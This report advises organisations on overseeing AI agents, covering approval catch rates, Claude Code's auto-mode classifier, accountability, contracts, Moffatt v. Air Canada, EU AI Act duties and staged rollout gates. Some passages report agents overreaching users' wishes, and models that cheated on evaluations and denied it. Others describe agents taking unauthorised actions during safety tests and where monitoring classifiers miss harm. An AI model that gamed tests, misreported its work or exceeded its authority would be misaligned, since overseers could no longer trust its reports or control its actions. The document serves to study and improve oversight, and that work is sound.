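Anthropic's Claude Code can require its user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. In auto mode, a separate classifier model checks actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares the two. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the comparison to explain a change to the default setting, so it had an interest in the result.

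Its usage data show that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People may reject a plan because they prefer another design, but the contrast suggests that they do object when a request requires some thought.

The best evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked in a test environment through a research vendor. They knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The researchers did not randomly assign sessions to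 one reviewer or the other, but this comparison didn't require it because a tester and the classifier judged every command.

Only six commands that a tester refused got past auto mode, so using both reviewers would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline fits approval fatigue, but 17% is already low, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have looked less carefully than a developer protecting a real database would.

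Anthropic's comparison of harm in real use is weaker. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions could be very different. Anthropic reports no random assignment, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons. The figures are consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but they can't show that it cuts harm by more than half.

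The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

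A shop can't assume that an automated reviewer would catch 89% of its wrong refunds. The danger in Anthropic's test was visible in the command, but a refund for a kettle the customer dropped looks the same as a refund for one the courier broke.

It also cannot assume that its employees would catch only 13.6%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, catch rates ranged from 45% to 76%.

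Harmful requests made up half of all requests in that experiment and seven in 18 in Yan's, but Anthropic's testers saw only one per session. People caught the smallest share where harmful requests were rarest, as we would expect from Bainbridge's argument. The studies differed in their tasks and participants, though, so rarity may not be the cause. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. An organisation therefore needs to measure its own catch rate.

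### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a review costs c per action, each action has a probability p of being harmful, a harmful action loses L, and reviewers have a catch rate of r. Review pays when:

c < r × p × L

An action with a 1% chance of losing $1,000 has an expected loss of $10. If reviewing it costs $2, the review is worthwhile only when the reviewer catches more than 20% of harmful actions. A reviewer who catches half of them saves $5 per review on average, but one who catches 13.6% saves only $1.36, which is less than the review costs.

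The same rule can set an approval limit for refunds. A check that takes one minute of a $30-an-hour employee's time costs $0.50. With a 1% error rate and a 50% catch rate, checking saves more than it costs only for refunds above $100, which happens to be the shop's limit. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the limit would rise to about $368.

When reviewing is poor, the organisation should often improve it rather than review less. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best presentation raised the catch rate from 45% to 76%. It took 17 seconds longer to review than the bare description, which costs about 14 cents at $30 an hour. For the action with an expected loss of $10, the improvement would be worth about $3.

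The rule leaves out the cost of refusing good requests. Reviewers using the best presentation refused 14% of the legitimate ones. If each wrongful refusal costs the shop $5 in complaints and repeated work, these refusals add an average of about 70 cents to each review, more than the employee's time costs. The rule also treats each action separately. When a fault causes hundreds of wrong refunds, catching an early one can prevent the rest, so the first few checks are worth much more than $60 times the error rate.

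IMDA suggests tracking how often employees overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a low override rate or very short response times may be signs of rubber-stamping. But a low override rate may also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. To tell which, the shop can measure r by planting wrong refunds among the real requests, with payment disabled, and counting how many of these the employees refuse. If they refuse 10 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so a single round gives only a rough estimate. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a system's failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. The shop should therefore plant few requests and tell employees afterwards which ones were tests.

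### Choosing what needs approval

An organisation can have people approve every step or only the consequential ones, check a sample afterwards, or use an automated reviewer that escalates doubtful cases to a person. Suppose the shop's agent takes 30 steps on each of 300 daily claims, and one claim in ten exceeds $100.

| Option | Employees' daily work | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
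| Approve every step | 9,000 requests, or 40 hours at 16 seconds each | Gives someone a chance to stop any bad step | Far too many requests to read carefully |
| Approve consequential steps | 30 requests, or 30 minutes at a minute each | Concentrates attention on large losses | Misses harm that builds up from minor steps |
| Sample afterwards | 15 refunds, or 15 minutes | Finds repeated errors cheaply | Can't prevent a single irreversible action |
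| Automated review with escalation | Only the escalated cases | Checks every action at any hour | Can miss harm, and people may approve what it escalates |

Approving every step is rarely sensible outside a short trial, because too many requests can lead users to turn approval off, leaving the organisation with no checkpoints. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports to users who had turned approval off, and explains that they accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session.

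Sampling works best on common errors. If a fault makes 10% of refunds wrong and the employee notices half of the errors they see, reading 15 refunds a day gives a 54% chance of finding the problem on the first day. If only two refunds in 300 are wrong, finding the problem takes about 20 days on average. That delay may be acceptable for $60 refunds but not for changes to customers' bank details.

Escalation solves less than it seems to, because a person still has to make the right decision. In Yan's experiment, an automated reviewer handled eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants still approved those seven actions 46% of the time. They blocked slightly fewer of them than participants who reviewed all 18 actions, despite having fewer decisions to make. An automated reviewer that blocks actions itself avoids this weakness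 but will sometimes stop legitimate work. Claude Code's auto mode blocks first and lets the agent look for a safer method. It goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so the user takes over just when the agent's behaviour looks most suspicious. The user should see why the classifier blocked the earlier attempts.

IMDA recommends requiring human approval for high-stakes actions, which in the shop could include accusing a customer of fraud, for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour, such as opening payroll records. It also recommends letting users set their own checkpoints, such as a purchase limit. IMDA counts payments as irreversible, so the shop's $100 allowance is an exception, justified only because the shop can afford to lose that much. If no approver is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

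For long tasks, the timing of a checkpoint matters too. The 48 participants in *When Should Users Check?* (Salerno et al., 2025) preferred confirming work partway through to confirming it all at the end. In the shop, an employee could confirm that the agent has the right order before it writes to the courier, the customer and the warehouse.

Australian Signals Directorate guidance states that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. An agent that has misunderstood a refund, or that a fraudster has deceived, may treat the payment as routine and not request approval. Automated review partly conflicts with this rule because a model decides which cases reach a person. The shop can satisfy the rule by fixing a list of actions that always need an employee's approval and using the automated reviewer only for the rest. The agencies suggest a similar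 arrangement, in which several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and a person also approves high-stakes ones.

The organisation should also avoid letting each employee choose their own checkpoints. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the kind of work explained only 2%. If the shop's employees set their own limits, the agent's autonomy could depend more on who was on duty than on the size of the refund. Users' own rules also performed worst in Yan's experiment, blocking about 20 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action, mostly because people set their rules to "ask" and then said yes. Most participants were randomly assigned, but later recruits all joined the group that wrote rules.

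Permanent permissions need similar caution. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so a product shouldn't treat it as a reason to stop asking. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, remembers approved commands but can ask again when a similar command looks suspicious. In the shop, approving 50 refunds for broken kettles shouldn't automatically authorise a refund to a new bank account.

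### Approval as a source of authority

People also defend human approval for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi trace the idea of a human in the loop to several traditions, including aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm, and autonomous weapons, where the person authorises a consequential act. Someone can be good at authorising such acts even if a machine is better at spotting mistakes. X0PA, for example, leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers, and a rejected candidate may reasonably want a person to have made that choice. Bainbridge expected people to remain involved in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them.

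Yan's results give this defence some support. Of the people asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had requested the call. Yan counts this as a failure to block overreach, but some people may have been glad of the call. Approval lets people authorise things they hadn't thought to ask for, and a catch rate doesn't measure this benefit. A shop employee, however, is spending the shop's money, so their approval carries authority only within limits the shop has set.

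The defence is much weaker when the approver doesn't know what they are approving or can't refuse. The approver then only appears to have authority, and their signature mainly determines who is blamed. They may not notice the difference, since people in all three of Yan's groups felt similarly in control though they blocked very different amounts of overreach.

An organisation that wants human approval for the sake of authority can add that value to the break-even rule. Review is then worthwhile when c < r × p × L + v, where v is the value of a person's decision apart from any errors it catches. For a $60 refund, v is probably close to zero, and a manager who approves the refund policy once exercises more real authority than an employee who clicks through 300 payments. For closing a customer's account or accusing someone of fraud, v may be high enough to justify a person's decision every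 time. The shop should then give that person the evidence and time to decide, and rely on other controls to catch most of the errors.

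## Who answers for what an agent does

When a company promises to be accountable for its agents, it may mean that it can work out what an agent did, that a named person can change or stop the agent, or that someone will pay for the damage. A company can do one of these without the others. A shop might have a complete record of 40 wrong refunds that nobody had the power to stop, or it might compensate customers for errors it can't explain.

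### A wrong payment by agents that followed their rules

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a case in which several agents work together on a task, such as approving payments, and produce a wrong result. The planning, retrieval and execution agents each act within a limited scope, and fragmented logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

The agencies give no further details, so suppose the shop orders 300 kettles and gets an invoice for $9,000. Twenty kettles are missing, and the manufacturer replaces the invoice with one for $8,400 under a new number. The planning agent lists both invoices as due. The retrieval agent looks for an approved order behind each invoice and finds the same order twice. The execution agent may pay any invoice under $10,000 that has an approved order, so it pays both, and the shop overpays by $9,000.

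To find the cause, an investigator has to follow both invoices through all three agents. If each agent had a separate log, each log would show a successful task. The agencies recommend a unified log of everything agents send one another, references to the sources they used, and a record of any authority one agent passes to another. With these, the investigator would see that the same order number was returned for both invoices. The log should also record which instructions were in force that day and who approved them. The investigator could then see that no agent broke a rule, and that the shop had never told any of them to check whether it had already paid for an order.

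As with the Replit deletion, the investigator shouldn't rely on the agents' own explanations. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that policymakers should treat records that the surrounding software captured at the time as the only source of truth. That rule is too strict for the shop, because the manufacturer's email about the replacement invoice is also good evidence.

The shop also needs someone who can act on the finding. The World Economic Forum playbook lists five decisions that need named owners in every deployment: defining the agent's role, granting it authority, accepting the risk, supervising consequential events and approving material changes. Under the playbook, the deployment's owner is accountable for the results. In the kettle case, if each of the three agents had a separate owner, every owner could truthfully report that their agent had worked, which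 is why one person should own the whole chain.

Suppose the shop names the finance manager as the agent's owner. It can test whether the manager controls the agent by asking them to halt a trial payment run without seeking permission, and then to have a check for duplicate orders added. If the manager can only send a request to the IT department, they are a contact person and someone else controls the agent.

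The log and the finance manager's role as the agent's owner don't determine who bears the loss. The shop can ask the manufacturer to return the $9,000. If the manufacturer is insolvent, the shop loses the money unless an insurer or the agent's developer has to cover it. Even if the log shows that the developer's latest update removed a check for duplicates, the shop may still recover nothing if its contract excludes such losses. The finance manager doesn't normally have to pay personally.

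### How Singapore divides the work

IMDA's framework starts from the principle that organisations and people remain accountable for what their agents do. It then divides responsibilities among four internal groups and sets out what to require of outside suppliers.

| Group | Responsibilities | What this could mean in the kettle case |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access, and procedures for risk and escalation | Decide whether agents may pay manufacturers, and how much |
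| Product team | Define requirements, then build, test and monitor the agent and teach people to use it | Test the agents with replacement invoices |
| Security staff | Set baseline protections, study likely threats and attack the system in tests | Try to get a forged invoice paid |
| Users | Use agents responsibly, complete training, follow policy and report faults promptly | Report that a manufacturer has queried a second payment |
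| Outside suppliers | Accept clear contractual obligations, disclose capabilities and data handling, and provide security features | Supply records of what the agents did |

IMDA offers the internal division of work as an illustration, since companies are organised differently. The division assigns work to groups, so a company that copies it still has to name individuals. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. It recommends documenting a named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers intervention, where difficult cases go, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

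One of IMDA's case studies shows a more specific division of responsibility. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft research sections of internal reports. A use case owner answers for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls. The in-house AI team builds and monitors the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The AI team also watches for changes to the model and handles updates, so the specialists don't have to work out why the drafts are suddenly different. The case study doesn't report how this arrangement worked when a draft was wrong.

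### What to put in the supplier's contract

IMDA recommends considering contract provisions on security, performance and data protection, and asking suppliers for logs of tool calls and access. The terms below cover the issues most likely to matter after a wrong payment. Their time periods are starting points for negotiation, not legal standards.

| Subject | What the deployer should ask for |
|---|---|
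| Logs | Complete records of actions and messages between agents, in a format the deployer can export, within one day of a request and for an agreed period after the contract ends |
| Model changes | Thirty days' notice of changes to the model, instructions or tools, with time to test and the option to keep the old version meanwhile. Urgent security fixes can come first, with notice the same day |
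| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of finding a fault or breach that could affect the deployer, even if it first appeared at another customer, and a duty to preserve the evidence |
| Loss | A statement of who pays for wrong payments, outsiders' claims and the investigation, with a liability cap that reflects how much the agent can spend |

If the shop pays $500 a month for the agent and the contract caps the supplier's liability at a year's fees, the shop can recover at most $6,000. That leaves $3,000 of the kettle overpayment uncovered, or $54,000 of the $60,000 run of wrong refunds described earlier.

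The shop should also look for a clause that requires it to review everything the agent does. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, warns that having a human in the loop can shift liability to users while providers disclaim the harm their systems cause. If the shop bought the agent to make payments without someone reviewing each one, the clause makes the shop responsible for checks that neither side expects it to do.

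A small shop may have to accept the supplier's standard terms. Where a supplier's security or control features fall short, IMDA suggests finding another product, building one in-house or narrowing the agent's use. The shop can respond to a low liability cap in the same way. If it could recover at most $6,000 and needs two days to notice wrong payments, limiting the agent's payments to $3,000 a day keeps the likely loss within that amount.

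### What Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot

A supplier contract can help a company recover its losses, but it doesn't remove the company's obligations to customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim by a customer who had relied on the airline's chatbot.

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights at full price, applied within days and was refused. An airline representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

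Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for all the information there, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

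The airline was liable for negligent misrepresentation because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The decision doesn't make companies liable for every chatbot error regardless of care. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and kept the results could at least argue that it had taken reasonable care.

Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so that defence failed. It also provided no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted the figure Moffatt had been quoted. A shop that can't produce its terms or its agent's log could lose an argument it might otherwise have won.

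The decision's reach is limited. Business Law Today points out that it didn't come from a court, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the case, calls it an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot only gave information and took no action, and Air Canada didn't explain how the chatbot worked. Still, the reasoning fits a refund agent that wrongly tells a customer to throw away a kettle because the money is on its way.

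### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but its main duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A company preparing from older guidance, including IAPP's article, may be working to the original August 2026 deadline.

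An ordinary refund agent would probably fall into neither group, but a recruitment agent would usually be high-risk. The European Commission publishes the current duties in *Article 14*, on human oversight, and *Article 26*, on deployers. Article 14 requires providers, the Act's term for developers, to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely.

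Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, and if it has reason to think normal use may pose a risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A deployer whose supplier holds all the logs may therefore comply with the Act and still be unable to explain a rejected job application, which is one reason to settle access to the logs in the contract.

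A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, this happens when a company changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If the shop's manager starts using a general-purpose office agent to rank job applicants, the shop could become the provider of a recruitment system. The original developer would normally have to supply documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system.

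Systems already in use before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent whose supplier keeps altering it may soon lose the exemption. Every deployer, including the shop, must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, though it doesn't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

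### Where the law on agents is untested

The EU Act lets authorities impose fines, but it doesn't specify who compensates a customer or who bears the loss from a mistaken payment. Lawyers have to apply older rules to agents to settle those questions.

Whether software can make a contract is one of the easier questions. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act validates contracts formed by electronic agents. The UN's trade law commission also published a model law on automated contracting in 2024, though it has no legal force until a country adopts it.

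Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent exceeds its instructions. Agency law binds a company to acts within its agent's actual or apparent authority. If the shop limits its agent to $100 and the agent promises a customer $500, the customer could argue that the promise looked authorised because the shop had put the agent in charge of refunds. But agency law developed around human agents, who owe their employers loyalty, and the shop can't sue its software for breaching that duty as it could sue a person.

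*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports a warning from the legal scholar Noam Kolt that agency law may give operators an incentive to supervise their agents less, if liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the operator exercises. Strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault, would remove that incentive, and *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends it. The drawback is that a careful company would pay as much for a given accident as a careless one, although it should have fewer accidents.

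*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes instead that every agent doing significant business be registered to a responsible legal person. An injured outsider would then know whom to pursue, but someone would still have to decide how much the responsible person owed.

Europe is already moving towards strict liability for makers of defective products. The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, covers software and defects that arise as a system learns after deployment. Courts will presume a defect if the claimant shows damage and the defendant withholds technical evidence that the court has ordered it to produce. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, for harm such as injury or damaged property, so the shop couldn't use it to recover its $9,000.

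In the gym booking described earlier, the customer whom Andrew's assistant removed from the waiting list hadn't relied on anything it told them, so negligent misrepresentation doesn't fit. They might blame Andrew, the assistant's developer or the gym whose software allowed the cancellation, but *Moffatt* offers little guidance on how to divide the loss among the three.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

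Naming a responsible person can do harm if that person has no real control. Elish (2019) developed this objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* from several high-profile accidents with automated systems and the media coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as the ethnographers' organisation EPIC summarises Elish's idea. *Unsafe at any AUC* gives the example of an accident with an Uber autonomous car that had a safety driver as backup. Footage from inside the car showed gaps in the driver's ability to take over.

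In the kettle case, suppose a clerk has to approve 140 payments every Friday. The screen shows the manufacturer, the amount and the bank account, but not the order number, so the clerk approves both kettle payments. Blaming the clerk would be unfair, and a good log can make this worse because the clerk's may be the only human name in it. The log should therefore also identify whoever designed the screen and set the $10,000 limit.

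People may tend to blame the clerk anyway. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) proposes that observers hold the human in a human-AI team more responsible because they think the AI has less freedom to choose. Supervisors themselves may not hold the developer more responsible when a system limits their choices. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people monitored a simulated autonomous drone through ten critical situations. Support software that restricted their interventions didn't change how responsible they thought the AI or its developer was.

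*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) responds to this problem by arguing that responsibility should rest with people who have both room to decide and something to lose. People in a moral crumple zone have something to lose but no room to decide. The framework was written for public bodies, which need clear human responsibility to keep their democratic legitimacy, but a shop can use the same rule. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds a test of whether blame is fair, based on whether the person could practically have acted differently and whether they understood the situation well enough. The clerk could have refused the second kettle payment but had no reason to.

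If responsibility follows authority, the clerk answers only for payments they had reason to question based on what was on the screen. The product lead answers for not testing duplicate invoices, and the finance manager answers for any payments made after they learned of the fault. The director who let agents pay up to $10,000 without a check for duplicates answers for accepting that risk.

### Whether organisations can make responsibility follow authority

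A shop can test part of this division of responsibility before launch by planting 20 duplicate invoices among the clerk's usual payments, as it can with wrong refunds. If the clerk catches only three, the shop can't rely on the clerk to prevent duplicates. Showing the order number on the screen may help, but it won't prevent approval fatigue. A manager who sees the result and changes nothing has taken responsibility for any duplicates the shop later pays.

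Responsibility is harder to assign when no one inside the shop has complete control. The finance manager can stop the agents but can't change the developer's model. The shop can still hold the manager responsible for continuing to use a model with a known fault. But the manager must realistically be able to stop the agents, which requires staff who can take over and senior managers who don't punish every delay.

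The rule could also encourage people to avoid authority. A director who never asks how the payment agents work could later claim to have had no control over them, and Kolt fears operators might make a similar claim. People must therefore also answer for the decision to leave a job unassigned. If the director approved the agents without naming anyone to check for duplicates, the director is responsible for that omission.

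PwC's arrangement suggests that a large firm can assign these roles in detail, though its specialists could become a crumple zone too. The system produces drafts in seconds, and the specialists have to check that they are accurate and complete. It is fair to hold them responsible for that only if they have time to open the sources and the freedom to reject a draft. Article 26 will require that people overseeing high-risk systems have authority and support, but the employer will still decide how many drafts or payments each person reviews.

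Before the agents make their first payment, the shop should sign and date a written record of who answers for what, because the people who investigate the clerk after a $9,000 loss may be the same people who designed the screen and set the limit.

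## The evidence needed to move an agent up or back a stage

With limits, approvers and named owners in place, the shop still has to decide when its refund agent may do more and when it should do less. An agent usually starts with offline tests. It then runs alongside staff without acting, handles a small share of real claims under supervision, works more widely within limits, and finally works with less supervision. An agent with a low-risk task may start partway along, but skipping a stage loses the evidence it would have produced.

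### Offline tests

Offline tests run the agent on settled claims in a test system. They find common errors with little effort and can cover situations too dangerous to try on customers, such as a message with hidden instructions to refund everyone. The shop should include extra examples of rare cases, and public accounts of failures can suggest some. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user-reported incidents, 622 of them involving destructive actions. The reports are unverified and nobody counted the runs that went well, so they can't provide an error rate.

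An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. It warns that a model may appear to complete a difficult task when it has exploited a weakness in the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI tested on cyber security tasks cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The refund agent might find the original outcome of each claim in the order history and copy it. The shop should delete those outcomes from the test copy and judge the results by the records in the copied payment system rather than the agent's own report.

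The shop can also measure cheating directly. Efroni (2026) points out in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it. Efroni's method plants detectable shortcuts in the tasks so that software can count how often an agent takes one. The shop could leave a file named "approved outcomes" in the test copy and count how often the agent opens it, though an agent that ignores this file may still use a shortcut that nobody planted. The copy must also be properly isolated. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes a UK safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

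Even an agent that passes its tests honestly may fail in live use. In a VentureBeat survey from August 2026, 61% of respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment had, in the previous 12 months, seen an agent or other LLM feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that affected customers (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The survey's 140 respondents were self-selected readers and panel members. The survey also counts a company with one failure among 50 systems the same as a company whose only system failed, so 61% is not the chance that a tested agent will fail.

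### Running alongside staff

In the next stage, often called shadow mode, the agent receives live claims and records what it would do, while employees handle the claims as usual. Software blocks all of the agent's payments and messages. The shop learns how well the agent handles current products and badly written complaints, and whether it can keep up on a busy Monday.

The comparison is fair only if employees decide before they see the agent's answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent. The researchers had randomly set the agent to favour one option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if employees saw the agent's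 answer first in shadow mode, the shop would mistake the agent's influence on them for accuracy.

Suppose the agent and the employees disagree on 180 of 3,000 claims over ten days. A senior employee should settle those claims without knowing which answer came from the agent. The senior employee should also read a random sample of the 2,820 claims they agreed on, because both could be wrong in the same way, for example by counting the 30 days from the wrong date.

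Shadow mode can't reveal anything that depends on the agent acting. If the agent decides to ask a customer for a photograph, the customer never receives the request, so nobody learns what the agent would have done with the reply. This stage also doesn't test the payment connection or the people who will approve payments.

### From a small pilot to less supervision

In a small supervised pilot, the agent handles some real claims and an employee approves every payment. If the shop picks 5% of customers at random, the agent gets about 15 claims a day, and staff can't give it only the easy ones. The shop can now see how customers answer the agent's questions, whether approvers understand its requests, and how much time it saves, which the shop needs to begin estimating the agent's financial value. Whenever an employee rightly rejects a payment, the shop should count it as an error by the agent,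 even though no money moved, because no employee will be there to stop such a payment once the agent pays without approval.

A pilot of this size will probably miss rare errors, and fraudsters may not have noticed the agent yet. Employees may also review more carefully during a pilot, when managers are interested, than they will six months later.

In wider use within limits, the agent serves all customers and pays refunds of up to $100 without approval, while employees read a sample afterwards. The greater volume exposes rarer errors and seasonal problems, and shows how long the shop takes to detect them. Complaints are a poor substitute for the sample because a customer whose valid claim the agent refused will probably write in, but one who received $60 by mistake probably won't. Some complaints arrive late, so the shop should wait several weeks after the last refund in a count before treating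 the count as final. Even a year at this stage won't show how the agent would handle a $400 claim, because it has never had to decide one alone.

The last stage reduces supervision, so evidence accumulates more slowly. An employee who reads 15 refunds a day will have read 300 after 20 days. At five a day, this takes 60 days, and the shop will be slower to notice if the agent gets worse. Cheng and colleagues recommend reducing only people's direct participation, while keeping monitoring, audit records and the ability to roll back throughout. The shop can therefore review a smaller random sample of refunds, but it should never stop sampling.

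### What a clean record supports

Suppose the agent completes 300 refunds in the pilot, someone checks them all perfectly, and none is wrong. The true error rate may still be above zero. If each refund independently has a probability p of being wrong, the chance of 300 correct refunds in a row is (1 − p)^300. For p = 1%, that is 4.9%. The usual upper bound on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which the chance of such a clean record falls to 5%. For n refunds without an error:

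(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n

With n = 300, the bound is just under 1%. An agent with a true error rate of 1% or more would produce such a clean record less than one time in 20. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the shop knew beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

At 300 claims a day, an error rate of 1% means three wrong refunds daily. If the shop can tolerate only about one every three days, it has to show that the error rate is at most 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 refunds without an error. A pilot handling 15 claims a day would need 200 days to reach that number. A small pilot can therefore rule out a bad agent much sooner than it can show that an agent is very good.

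A single error weakens the evidence considerably. The bound is then the value of p at which the chance of seeing no more than one error falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 = 0.05

The answer is about 1.6%, although the observed rate is only one in 300, or 0.33%.

These calculations assume that the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only a fraction r of errors, the probability that a refund is both wrong and noticed is r × p. A clean record of n refunds limits that product to about 3/n, so the upper bound on the error rate p is about 3/(n × r). For example, if the checker notices half of the errors, 300 apparently clean refunds support the claim that the error rate is below about 2%.

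| Errors noticed | Upper bound if the checker notices all errors | Upper bound if the checker notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 3 in 775 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0 in 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At the 13.6% catch rate Anthropic measured among paid testers, a clean record of 300 would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 7.3%. The catch rate is also uncertain. In the earlier example, employees refused 10 of 20 planted errors, so the bound could be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.7%. A cautious organization would use 3.7% or plant more errors to narrow the range.

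The refunds must also be independent, but real refunds often aren't. If a bad delivery produces ten nearly identical claims, the agent will probably get them all right or all wrong. In the extreme case, 300 refunds that arrive in 30 such batches count as only 30 independent runs, and the bound rises to 9.5%. Similarly, running one test case 300 times measures only how reliably the agent handles that case.

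A more tempting mistake is to restart the count after every error and promote the agent once it gets 300 refunds right in a row. An agent that gets 1% of refunds wrong will reach that streak after about 1,940 refunds on average, which takes less than a week at 300 a day. The shop has to decide in advance which refunds it will count.

Demanding a perfect record also holds back good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% has only a 55% chance of completing 300 refunds without an error. If the shop instead allows up to three errors in 775 refunds, the bound stays at 1% and the same agent passes 93% of the time, but the pilot is more than twice as long.

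### Writing the gate

The shop should write the gate before it has any results, while nobody has a reason to argue that an error shouldn't count. The simple gate described earlier (fewer than one overturned refund in 200 over two months) counts only the errors that approvers notice, sets no minimum number of refunds, and doesn't specify who decides. A fuller version might look like this.

| Part of the gate | What the shop writes |
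|---|---|
| Proposed change | From approval of every payment to payments up to $100 without approval |
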